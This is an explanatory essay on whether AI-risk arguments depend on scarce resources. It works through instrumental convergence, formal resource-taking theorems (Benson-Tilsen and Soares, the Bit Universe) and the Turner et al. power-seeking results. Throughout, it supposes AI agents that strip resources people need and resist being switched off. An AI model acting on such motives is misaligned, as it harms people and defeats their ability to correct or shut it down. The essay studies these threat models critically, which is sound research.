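# Do Arguments for AI Risk Depend on Scarce Resources?

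## The two arguments and what "unlimited resources" can mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. Two of the best-known arguments that philosophers and AI researchers have given for taking this risk seriously depend on quantities. According to the first, a capable AI system with almost any goal would find resources useful and would end up taking the ones people need to live. According to the second, people ought to reduce the risk because so much future value is at stake that even a small reduction is worth a great deal.

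If there were far more resources than anyone could use, one argument would seem to weaken and the other to strengthen. An AI would have less obvious reason to take anything from people, but humanity would have more to lose. If resources were infinite, even this would be unclear, because "unlimited resources" can mean at least four things, with different consequences.

### Why an AI would want more

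*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's running example is a chess robot, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gave it the single purpose of winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its purpose counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The resources at issue are very general. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) listed space, time, free energy and matter.

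In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis. He distinguished an agent's final goals, which it wants for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it wants as means. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will have humane goals.

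The standard illustration, in circulation since 2003, is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but making paperclips takes metal and energy, and the atoms in human bodies could be used for either. People might also switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the machine need not be conscious or have anything like human desires for any of this to follow. It only has to be very good at the tasks that bring power.

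In numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals and can act on a large scale.
2. Some of these systems will be misaligned: their goals will differ from the ones their makers meant them to have, and will give human welfare too little weight to hold them back.
3. For a wide range of final goals, more resources make success likelier or more complete.
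4. Such systems will therefore try to get more resources, and will not stop at a modest amount.
5. What they take will include things people need, so that more for the AI means less for people. *(This is the premise that seems to need scarcity.)*
6. They will be powerful enough to succeed.
7. So people will lose what they need to live.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* explicitly states premise 5, that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want, for its own use, the resources humans depend on. If metal and energy were inexhaustible and free, it is hard to see why the paperclip maker would take anyone else's.

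Scarcity also enters, less visibly, at premise 3. More is useful only to an agent that doesn't yet have enough. A small result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this exact. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of them. Write $V(\pi \mid h)$ for the expected value of plan $\pi$ given the history $h$ so far. Then

$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi \mid h) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi \mid h),$$

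where "sup" is, roughly, the best the agent can attain. Extra options cannot lower that best value, provided the old options stay available, keep their worth and cost nothing more. But the sign is "at least". Where the two sides are equal, the extra options are worth nothing to the agent, and it has no reason to pay even a little for them. Real acquisition also takes time and can provoke a response, and the inequality leaves all of that out. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contains a similar warning: one can treat money, energy or computing power as a kind of power that serves any end whatever, but only with a good deal of idealisation.

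Premise 4 has a different weakness. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that defenders of the argument often conflate: that resources or power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue them, and that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The strength of this objection doesn't depend on how plentiful resources are.

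The conclusion can also follow without premise 5. Bostrom's agent has reason to acquire resources and, separately, to remove threats to itself and its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, he notes that humans might be threats and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The paperclip example combines the two motives, since the machine has reason both to use humans' atoms and to stop them from switching it off. Abundant resources are relevant to the first motive, but whether they affect the second is a separate question.

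Bostrom anticipated the objection from plenty. He thought we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence with no rivals would settle for enough computing power to run its own mind. It could use surplus matter to run that mind faster and for longer, or to build backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to calculate better ways of arranging that planet, and to guard it. He allowed that the returns from extra resources might decline steeply, but argued that acquiring them would also become easier, because once an AI can build a self-copying space probe, one successful launch is enough to start settling a large part of the observable universe.

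### What a small cut in the risk is worth

The other argument fits into one line:

$$\text{value of reducing the risk} = \Delta p \times V$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and $V$ is the value that the catastrophe would destroy. If $V$ is eight billion lives, a reduction of one in a million is worth 8,000 lives.

The formula is older than the debate about AI. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* measures the danger of experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth by multiplying the probability of disaster by the world population, about six billion. A probability of 1.6 in ten billion therefore amounts to about one expected death. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies the same multiplication to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Risk-averse people consider a risk of disaster worse than its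 expected loss. The paper observes that the risk is at least as bad as the expected loss whether or not one is risk-averse, so the product serves as a minimum.

*Probing the Improbable* counts only the people alive at the time of the catastrophe, while granting that the loss of all future generations may be the largest part of the harm. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, include those generations. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes recent defences of longtermism as all appealing to the astronomical scale of the far future: our descendants could survive for a very long time, settle much of the accessible universe, and use its resources to support enormous numbers of people. So $V$ grows with the resources within humanity's reach. The argument requires that a catastrophe would reduce $V$, but not that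 anyone is short of anything.

### Three kinds of appetite

Both arguments usually assume expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option $A$ is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

The agent picks the option with the highest total. Omohundro expects advanced AIs to work this way because others can exploit any agent that doesn't. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend money travelling in circles. Bostrom finds such arguments less convincing, since an agent with a few incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker. It is safest to treat expected utility as a model that real AI systems may fit well or badly.

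In the model, nearly everything depends on the shape of $u$. Let $x$ be the amount of resources an agent has, and let $c$ and $k$ be fixed positive amounts. Three functions cover most of the relevant cases.

A *satiable* agent has the utility function $u(x) = \min(x/c,\, 1)$, which rises linearly until $x$ reaches $c$ and then stays constant. An agent that wants only a warm house is an example.

The *bounded but never satisfied* utility function is $u(x) = x/(x+k)$. It equals one half when $x$ equals $k$ and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Its slope, $k/(x+k)^2$, shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

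*Unbounded*: $u(x) = x$. Twice as much is always twice as good, and there is no ceiling.

With $c$ and $k$ both set at 10, the values come out as follows.

| Resources $x$ | $\min(x/10,\,1)$ | $x/(x+10)$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.909 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.990 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.99999 | 1,000,000 |

People often say "bounded" when they mean "satiable". A satiable function is always bounded, but a bounded function may keep rising forever, as the middle column shows. If an agent already has 100 units and is offered 900 more for free, the satiable agent is indifferent. The bounded agent accepts, for a utility gain of 0.081, and so does the unbounded one. If the agent must instead stake its 100 units on a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million, the unbounded agent accepts because the expected payoff is 10,000 units. The bounded agent refuses because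 it would give up a certain utility of 0.909 for an expected 0.01, and the satiable agent refuses too. So the bounded agent acts like the unbounded one when resources are free, and like the satiable one when it would have to risk what it has.

The unbounded agent will accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance if the prize is large enough, which is a further problem. Philosophers call the view that accepts such gambles "fanaticism". It matters to both arguments because a moral view about the future, like an AI's goals, can have any of the three shapes. On a bounded moral view, $V$ has a ceiling, however many galaxies people settle.

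Writers on AI risk mostly assume that the curve keeps rising. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the *Instrumental Convergence* page of If Anyone Builds It, the website of their 2025 book, argue that a superintelligence would rather not share the universe, because having all of it leaves more for any "open-ended preferences that aren't fundamentally satiable". That covers both the second and third functions. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about why alien civilisations might be lying dormant, likewise assumes that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and allows that value may rise more than proportionally with them. It makes an exception for civilisations that value knowledge shared among all their members, which gain little by expanding far beyond their own supercluster of galaxies because the distant parts eventually lose contact.

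A goal can also seem satiable when it isn't. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it has made 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it keeps checking and gathers more resources for further checks. Each check adds less than the last, but expected utility keeps rising as long as checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its time. The goal therefore has the first shape when measured in paperclips and something like the second when measured in resources.

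### Four things "unlimited" can mean

"Unlimited resources" runs together four assumptions:

- (a) a finite stock far larger than anyone's needs;
- (b) an infinite stock that an agent can reach only at a finite rate;
- (c) no binding limit at all, so that an agent can have whatever it wants at once;
- (d) a world that already contains infinite value, whatever the agent controls.

The vast but finite stock in (a) is closest to the universe as Bostrom describes it, where probes spread at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of space carries the remaining regions out of reach. His phrase "unlimited resource acquisition" describes an AI that never stops seeking more resources, even though the supply is limited. A large enough stock exceeds the needs of a satiable agent, but no finite stock exceeds those of an unbounded one. Case (a) raises the questions of whether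 an AI would take things it has little or no use for, which is the subject of a theorem on resource-taking, and whether an AI with so much else available would leave the Earth alone.

Under (b) nothing ever runs out, but at any given date the agent has only a finite amount. The speed of light limits how fast it can expand, and a sphere growing at constant speed takes in new volume at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Delay then has some of the same effects as scarcity. Omohundro's systems prefer to get resources sooner, because they can use them for longer and can shut out competitors, and the resources an AI built on Earth can get soonest are the ones people are using. Bostrom finds that even an agent that discounts the future exponentially would keep sending probes, because it discounts the resources used on a probe launched in 100 million years by the same factor as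 the benefit. This leaves open whether delay alone gives an AI reason to strip what is nearest, and what an agent should do if it can always gain by waiting a little longer before it uses what it has.

A limit is binding if it stops an agent from doing something it would otherwise do. With no binding limit, as in (c), the two sides of the inequality above are equal and one more tonne of iron is worth nothing to the agent. That removes the motive in premise 5. It does not obviously remove an agent's reasons to avoid being switched off or to keep others from interfering, and whether those reasons depend on scarcity is a separate question. Case (c) is easy to picture for a satiable agent, because the agent gets what it wants, provided it can be sure it has it. The assumption is barely coherent for an unbounded agent. Whatever amount it asks for, it would have preferred to ask for more, so it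 has no best choice.

In (d), the world's total value is infinite, but anyone's resources may still be limited. Suppose the universe goes on forever and contains infinitely many flourishing planets, nearly all of them too far away for anyone here to affect. A paperclip maker on Earth would be just as short of metal, so premise 5 is unaffected. The problem is with $\Delta p \times V$. If the world's total value is infinite with or without humanity, then $V$ should be the difference between two infinite totals, which ordinary arithmetic doesn't define. Infinite ethics is the study of how to compare such worlds, including whether there is another way to say that saving one planet's future makes such a world better.

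## Would an AI still take resources it does not need?

The claim that an AI would take what people need looks weakest when the AI can get everything it wants elsewhere. This can be checked with a small mathematical model from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), in which Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalize Omohundro's claims about resource-taking. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies AI risk, and concluded that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources "under a very general set of assumptions". They admit that the theorems are easy and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. But the model's assumptions are explicit, so one can remove scarcity and see which results still hold.

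### A universe cut into regions

The model's universe consists of $n$ regions. At each time step $t$, region $i$ is in some state $s_i^t$, and the agent chooses an action $a_i^t$ for it. Together these determine the region's next state:

$$s_i^{t+1} = T_i(a_i^t,\, s_i^t).$$

The agent's actions in one region can affect other regions only through its stock of resources, $R^t$. The agent divides as much of this stock as it likes among the regions, and the share $R_i^t$ that it gives to region $i$ determines which actions it can take there. The action HALT is always available and needs no resources. Each action returns a set of resources, $F_i(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t)$, which may be smaller or larger than the set that went in. The agent's stock at the next step is everything the regions returned plus whatever it held in reserve.

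Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the word "resource" broadly. A resource can be a technology that some actions require, or the means of space travel, without which the agent's actions in distant regions have no effect.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions, and only the final state counts:

$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i).$$

A strategy is a complete plan of actions and allocations. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy ends in the state with the highest total, and the model has no rule for choosing among tied strategies.

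Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that every set in the model is finite, to avoid dealing with infinitely many strategies. With finitely many possible outcomes, at least one is always best.

The division into regions lets us separate two reasons for altering one. An agent has a *final* reason to alter region $i$ if $U_i$ would be higher in some other state. It has an *instrumental* reason if altering the region would yield resources it can use elsewhere. From here on, $h$ is the region where people live. The agent is *indifferent* to $h$ if $U_h$ has the same value in every state. Any reason an indifferent agent has to alter $h$ must be instrumental.

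### When the agent may take, and when it must

The theorems use four more terms. A *null action* yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least the resources put in and at least one action returns more. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy doesn't need in other regions.

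Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. Their definition requires every step to return what it used, so the example fits only if one step is long enough to include both building the panels and recovering the energy.

Let $\mathrm{Opt}$ be the set of optimal strategies, and $\mathrm{Take}_h$ the set of strategies with at least one non-null action in $h$.

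*Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to $h$, and some cheap lunch in $h$ is compatible with an optimal strategy. Then

$$\mathrm{Opt} \cap \mathrm{Take}_h \neq \emptyset.$$

This means that at least one optimal strategy takes something from $h$. If a given optimal strategy doesn't, the agent can add the cheap lunch to it. Doing so changes only $h$, so total utility stays the same. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if $h$ has one, the result holds whatever the agent wants in other regions.

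*Theorem 2.* Let $u^*$ be the highest utility the agent can reach outside $h$ without using anything from $h$. Suppose there is a plan $b$ for the other regions, and a compatible cheap lunch $c$ in $h$ that supplies the resources $b$ needs, such that

$$U_{-h}(b) > u^*,$$

where $U_{-h}$ is the utility from all regions except $h$. Then, if the agent is indifferent to $h$,

$$\mathrm{Opt} \subseteq \mathrm{Take}_h.$$

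Every optimal strategy now takes something from $h$.

The proof is short. Combine $b$ and $c$ into one strategy $d$, which is feasible because $c$ supplies what $b$ needs. Since the agent is indifferent to $h$, that region always contributes the same constant, $k$, so $d$ is worth $U_{-h}(b) + k$. Now take any strategy $e$ whose actions in $h$ are all null. It gets nothing from $h$, so it can achieve at most $u^*$ elsewhere. Therefore

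$$U(e) \le u^* + k < U_{-h}(b) + k = U(d),$$

and $e$ isn't optimal.

*Theorem 3* drops the requirement of indifference. Let $\Delta_h$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of $U_h$, which is the most the agent could possibly lose in $h$. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if

$$U_{-h}(b) > u^* + \Delta_h.$$

So an agent that cares about the people's region will take from it anyway if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

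All three results concern whether the agent takes anything at all. A strategy belongs to $\mathrm{Take}_h$ if it includes at least one non-null action in $h$, so picking a single apple would be enough. The theorems alone don't show that the agent takes everything, or even enough to hurt anyone.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about a later family of theorems, objects that the model assumes utility functions depend on "resources", and calls this "a big assumption". The wording isn't quite right, because utility in the model depends on the states of regions. But Theorem 2 does require that resources from $h$ make some better state reachable elsewhere, which may not hold when resources are abundant.

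### With nothing in short supply

Suppose no limit stops the agent from bringing every region outside $h$ into the state it likes best without using anything from $h$. Then no plan $b$ can achieve more than $u^*$, so the condition $U_{-h}(b) > u^*$ fails.

In this case the theorem's conclusion is false, which doesn't follow from the failure of its condition alone. This is an inference from the model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't draw themselves. For an indifferent agent, every strategy is worth at most $u^* + k$. The agent can reach that value by doing its best elsewhere and choosing HALT in $h$ throughout, so leaving people alone is optimal. By Theorem 1, if $h$ contains a compatible cheap lunch, taking from people is also optimal, and scarcity would make it required.

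In places, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent will take any action that increases its resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. Their proofs support this only where the extra resources are of some use. *New paper*, MIRI's short announcement of the result, includes the qualification that the resources must be useful enough to justify extracting them.

The formal model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) also depends on scarcity. In the model, the world has a number of attributes, a machine's goal includes only some of them, and a constraint limits which combinations are possible. If the goal always favours more of each attribute it includes, and optimisation settles on a final state, then every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the machine keeps moving resources from the omitted attributes to the included ones. Without a constraint,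 such a goal has no best state to settle on, and raising one attribute no longer requires lowering another, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the omitted attributes to fall.

A tie gives people little security, though, because a very small consideration that the model doesn't describe would be enough to break it and decide their fate.

The most obvious one is that taking resources can itself reduce the agent's utility. In the model, actions have no downside apart from the resources they use up. If every action in $h$ also reduced the agent's utility by a billionth of a unit, every optimal strategy would leave $h$ alone. Acquiring resources in the real world usually has some downside of this kind.

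Under abundance, a slight preference about $h$ would also be enough to decide what happens to everyone in it. An agent with nothing to gain in other regions will leave $h$ alone if it slightly prefers $h$ as it is, and will rearrange $h$ if it slightly prefers another arrangement. Under scarcity, gains in other regions may outweigh that preference.

Doubt about its supply could lead an AI to take resources it does not need. The agent in the model knows what its actions will lead to, but a real one might suspect that its seemingly unlimited stock will run out. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, and that resources from $h$ would then be worth 2 units of utility. Taking them now has an expected value of 0.002, so the agent takes them unless doing so lowers its utility by more than that. This assumes that it has to decide now. If it can wait and take the resources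 only when the supply fails, doubt gives it no reason to act early, unless people might use the resources up in the meantime or learn to defend them.

A drawback of abundance is that it can remove an AI's reason to trade with people. Some writers expect capable AI systems to cooperate with people because trade is useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent that is indifferent to $h$ trades with people only when trade yields more than taking by force. If it gains nothing from additional resources, it gains nothing from trade, and people lose whatever influence they had as suppliers.

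The tie also depends on people being unable to interfere with the agent's plans elsewhere. In the model they cannot, because regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. A real agent might still act in $h$ to stop people from switching it off.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a string of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. In each region, at each step, the agent can burn one bit, which turns a 0 or a 1 permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region:

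$$U = \sum_i w_i \times (\text{number of 1s in region } i).$$

They prove that if $w_h = 0$, the other regions all have positive weights, and those regions contain at least $m$ zeros in total, then every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in $h$. This is much stronger than taking an apple, but it is specific to the Bit Universe and doesn't follow from the general theorems.

A six-bit version is small enough to work through by hand. The agent's own region, $g$, has a weight of 1 and starts as 000. People live in $h$ and have arranged it as 101 because they like it that way. The agent starts with no energy.

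Suppose first that the AI is indifferent to $h$. Without touching $h$, the best it can do is burn one bit of $g$ to flip another, which leaves $g$ with a single 1, so $u^* = 1$. If it burns all three bits of $h$, it gets three units of energy, turns $g$ into 111 and scores 3. No other way of using the bits scores as much, so $h$ ends as XXX.

If the agent instead starts with all the energy it needs, it can turn $g$ into 111 without using $h$. Each bit of $h$ can end up as 0, 1 or X, so $h$ has 27 possible final states, and the agent scores 3 in all of them. It doesn't need to burn the region, but it also has no reason to prefer 101 to the other 26 states.

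The result changes if the agent gives $h$ a positive weight, even a tiny one.

| Weight on $h$ | Final state of $h$, energy scarce | Final state of $h$, energy free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXX | any of 27 states |
| 0.01 | XXX | 111 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 |

With a weight of 0.01 and scarce energy, the agent still burns everything in $h$, because three 1s in $g$ are worth far more than anything it could preserve in $h$. With free energy, it has no reason to burn $h$, but it still flips the middle bit, because the total is 3.03 with 111 in $h$ and only 3.02 with 101. With a weight of 10 and scarce energy, the agent instead burns two bits of its own region, $g$, using one to flip the 0 in $h$ and the other to set the last bit of $g$ to 1, for a total of 31.

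With unlimited resources, the agent therefore has no instrumental reason to alter $h$, but any final reason remains. Unlimited resources also remove the obstacles to acting on that reason, because the agent no longer has to choose between improving $h$ by its own standards and improving somewhere else. If $U_h$ is highest at 101, the agent would keep the region as people like it and would never need to burn it for fuel. If $U_h$ is highest at 111, people lose their arrangement however much energy there is. That changes only one bit of three, but in a region with trillions of bits, a string of all 1s would preserve nothing of what people had made there.

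The example also shows that "no binding limit" has to cover every useful resource the agent could take. Free energy is enough here because energy is the only thing the agent can get from $h$. A paperclip maker with free energy but a fixed supply of metal would still be short of metal and have an instrumental reason to take the metal in people's cars.

A supply of energy can be endless but slow to arrive. Suppose the agent is indifferent to $h$ and receives one unit of energy every ten steps, forever. The original model counts only the final state, so the agent can wait thirty steps, fill $g$ with 1s and lose nothing, and the tie remains. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility summed over all time steps, which breaks the tie. Over 100 steps, an agent that waits for its energy scores 243, while one that burns $h$ immediately has filled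 $g$ by the fourth step and scores 294. An endless supply therefore protects people only if waiting doesn't lower the agent's score, or if the energy arrives as fast as the agent can use it.

### Infinitely many regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that everything is finite, which rules out literally unlimited resources. Without this assumption, their results can fail in at least two ways.

The sums can diverge. Suppose there are infinitely many regions like $g$, all with a weight of 1, and energy is free. A strategy that fills every region with 1s has infinite utility. So does a strategy that fills only every second region, although it seems obviously worse. The proof of Theorem 2 requires one total to be strictly greater than another, and one infinite total isn't greater than another. If the agent compares only totals, it has no reason to prefer burning $h$ to sparing it, but it also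 has no reason to do most of the things it supposedly cares about.

Giving more distant regions smaller weights can keep the totals finite, but then there may be no best strategy. Suppose region 1 has a weight of 1/2, region 2 has 1/4, region 3 has 1/8, and so on forever. Every bit is already a 1, except for a single 0 in region 1. The agent has no energy and needs one unit to flip that bit. It can get the unit by burning a 1 somewhere, which reduces its total by the weight of that region. The loss is smaller in region 10 than in region 9, and smaller still in region 11, so whichever region the agent picks, the next would have been better. This difficulty extends well beyond this model.

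If we add the people's region, $h$, with a weight of zero, the agent loses nothing by burning a bit there. It now has a best strategy, which is to take the energy from people. It strictly prefers their energy even though it has an infinite stock elsewhere, because every bit of that stock already has a use and, from the agent's point of view, theirs doesn't. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related point in reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, who expects machines to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. They argue that abundance elsewhere doesn't by itself make the resources here worthless.

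The condition in Theorem 2 does not detect this. There is no highest value among strategies that spare $h$, so $u^*$ is undefined. If we replace $u^*$ with the value those strategies approach, the strict inequality fails because burning $h$ achieves exactly that value, yet every optimal strategy still takes from $h$. In an infinite setting, then, the failure of the inequality no longer guarantees a tie.

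However, the agent's preference for taking from $h$ is extremely weak. It could spare people by burning a bit in region 40, which would lower its utility by less than a trillionth of a unit. Any concern for $h$ that outweighed this loss would be enough to protect it.

### What the model supports

Thorstad accepts the theorems but doubts that they give the argument about AI risk much support. He finds it plausible but unsurprising that agents who care nothing for humanity would treat it badly. As an example, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The argument is supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people, so it has to rely mostly on Theorem 3.

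According to Thorstad, Theorem 3 supports the claim that a powerful agent will sometimes find it worthwhile to move resources from one region to another. Most actors do this, and often they should. He argues that Benson-Tilsen and Soares haven't shown that the agent would move enough to disempower humanity permanently. He is right about the general theorems, which moving a single apple would satisfy. The Bit Universe does contain catastrophic transfers, but only because its agent values nothing except the number of 1s.

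Thorstad calls a related difficulty the "wise fool problem". An agent clever enough to overpower humanity could presumably represent moral reasons, and existing AI systems already reproduce many human moral judgments. Yet the model's agent has preferences as crude as a counting rule. Philosophers have developed many ways of resisting objectionable trade-offs, including constraints on what one may do to people for the sake of a better total, and extra priority for the worst off. Thorstad asks why a superintelligent agent couldn't adopt some of them. He recognises that an agent could understand moral reasons without being motivated by them, but says that anyone who expects this has to argue for it. The model can't be used to show that the motivation would be missing, since its utility function is an input. But understanding alone wouldn't be enough in the model, because knowing exactly what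 people want in $h$ would change nothing unless $U$ depended on it.

Thorstad borrows bounded utility, among other devices, from decision theory, and its effect depends on how much the agent already has. Suppose an agent with the utility function $x/(x+10)$ is using a million units of resources outside $h$ and could get another thousand by stripping $h$. It would gain about one hundred-millionth of a unit of utility, whereas with the unbounded function $u(x) = x$ it would gain 1,000. If stripping $h$ would also lower the agent's utility by more than it gains, the agent won't do it. So an agent with bounded utility that already has a great deal needs to care only very slightly about people to leave them alone. An agent indifferent to people would still strip $h$, because by Theorem 2 even a gain of a hundred-millionth of a unit is enough.

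Thorstad also proposes simple technical fixes. Designers could have the agent estimate the probability $\gamma$ that people would judge an act to be morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by $\gamma$ or $\gamma^2$. In the six-bit example with scarce energy, burning $h$ is worth 3 and sparing it is worth 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 for burning and 1 for sparing, the adjusted values are 0.3 and 1, and the agent spares $h$. With free energy, both acts were worth 3, and the adjustment makes the agent prefer to spare $h$. But if burning $h$ were worth 1,000, the adjusted value would be 100, or 10 with $\gamma^2$, and the agent would burn it. If the agent's utility is unbounded, a large enough gain can always outweigh the penalty. Thorstad also suggests having the agent ignore any act for which $\gamma$ falls below a threshold. This avoids the problem of large gains but depends just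 as heavily on an accurate estimate of $\gamma$.

Thorstad's sharpest objection to the Bit Universe concerns the weight $w_h$. The weight is set outside the model, presumably by the agent's designers, and Thorstad thinks it would be "a simple matter" for them to make it large. Resources would then flow into the human region from everywhere else, which is "not obviously a bad thing". In the bottom row of the table, the agent does burn most of its own region for the sake of $h$, but it uses those resources to turn 101 into 111. A large weight makes the agent care a great deal about $h$ without making it want what the people there want.

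Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect $U_h$ to differ from what people value, because human preferences are complicated and an AI's preferences would be independent of them. Thorstad correctly replies that neither claim follows from their theorems, and that they don't argue for either in enough detail to establish it. Whether designers can get $U_h$ to match what people value depends on how AI systems acquire their goals, not on how much energy or matter there is.

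## Reasons to seek power and survival that do not depend on scarcity

Bostrom listed five things that agents with very different final goals would find useful: survival, keeping their present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Only the last is directly about resources. An AI with limitless metal and energy could not use them if someone switched it off, and it might lose more than an AI with few resources would. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 40% of its aim if resources are scarce, all of it if they are plentiful, and none of it if people switch it off first. A 10% chance of shutdown then reduces the share it can expect to achieve by 4 percentage points under scarcity and by 10 under abundance.

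This reason to avoid shutdown applies only if the AI needs time. If it could get everything it wanted immediately, and the result would last without it, a later shutdown wouldn't affect its goal. But an AI whose resources arrive slowly has to keep running to use them, and so does one whose goal needs constant upkeep.

Researchers have tried to prove that reasons like these hold for most goals. They don't mention scarcity in their proofs, but they assume that nearly everything is finite, so it isn't obvious that the results hold when resources are unlimited.

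### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. In each of finitely many states, the agent picks one of finitely many actions, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function $R$ gives every state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

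Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$. Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they average this quantity over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

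They subtract $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the state it is already in. The remaining steps have a total weight of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. Power is then an average reward per step, so it stays finite even for an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

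Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that people have switched off stays in one state forever, and its average reward is 1/2. An agent that can immediately move to the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3 on average. With $n$ states to choose from, the average is $n/(n+1)$.

| States the agent can choose from | Power |
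|---|---|
| 1 (switched off) | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

Turner and colleagues don't apply this to abundance, but it implies that abundance removes nearly all of an agent's reason to add to its options while leaving its reason to stay on as strong as ever. In this example, an agent with 1,000 options gains about a millionth of a unit from one more. It would lose almost half a unit if it were shut down, which is nearly the most that any agent could lose from shutdown.

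An agent's best plan is to shut down if the off state has the highest reward, so Turner and colleagues ask what holds for *most* goals. They take a reward function, reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and count how many assignments favour staying on. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is "off", and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Two put the 3 on "off", and the other four make it best to stay on. With 1,000 alternatives to "off", shutdown is best in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

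Their general theorem compares two states, one of which offers a relabelled copy of every option the other offers. The state with more options has the greater power under at least as many reward functions as the state with fewer. Under some further conditions, moving towards it is also optimal at least as often. The proof pairs up reward functions. Whenever the smaller set of options is better under one reward function, swapping the rewards between that set and its copy produces another under which the larger set is better. In Pac-Man, for example, even without the game's usual scoring, it is best to avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, because dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others.

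Shutdown matters so much here because it is permanent. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, their power differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also shows that if every state can reach every other, all of them have equal power at $\gamma = 1$. An AI with plentiful resources could quickly replace a lost factory, so the loss would barely affect its power. Abundance makes many losses reversible, but a shutdown is reversible only if people would switch the AI back on with its goals intact.

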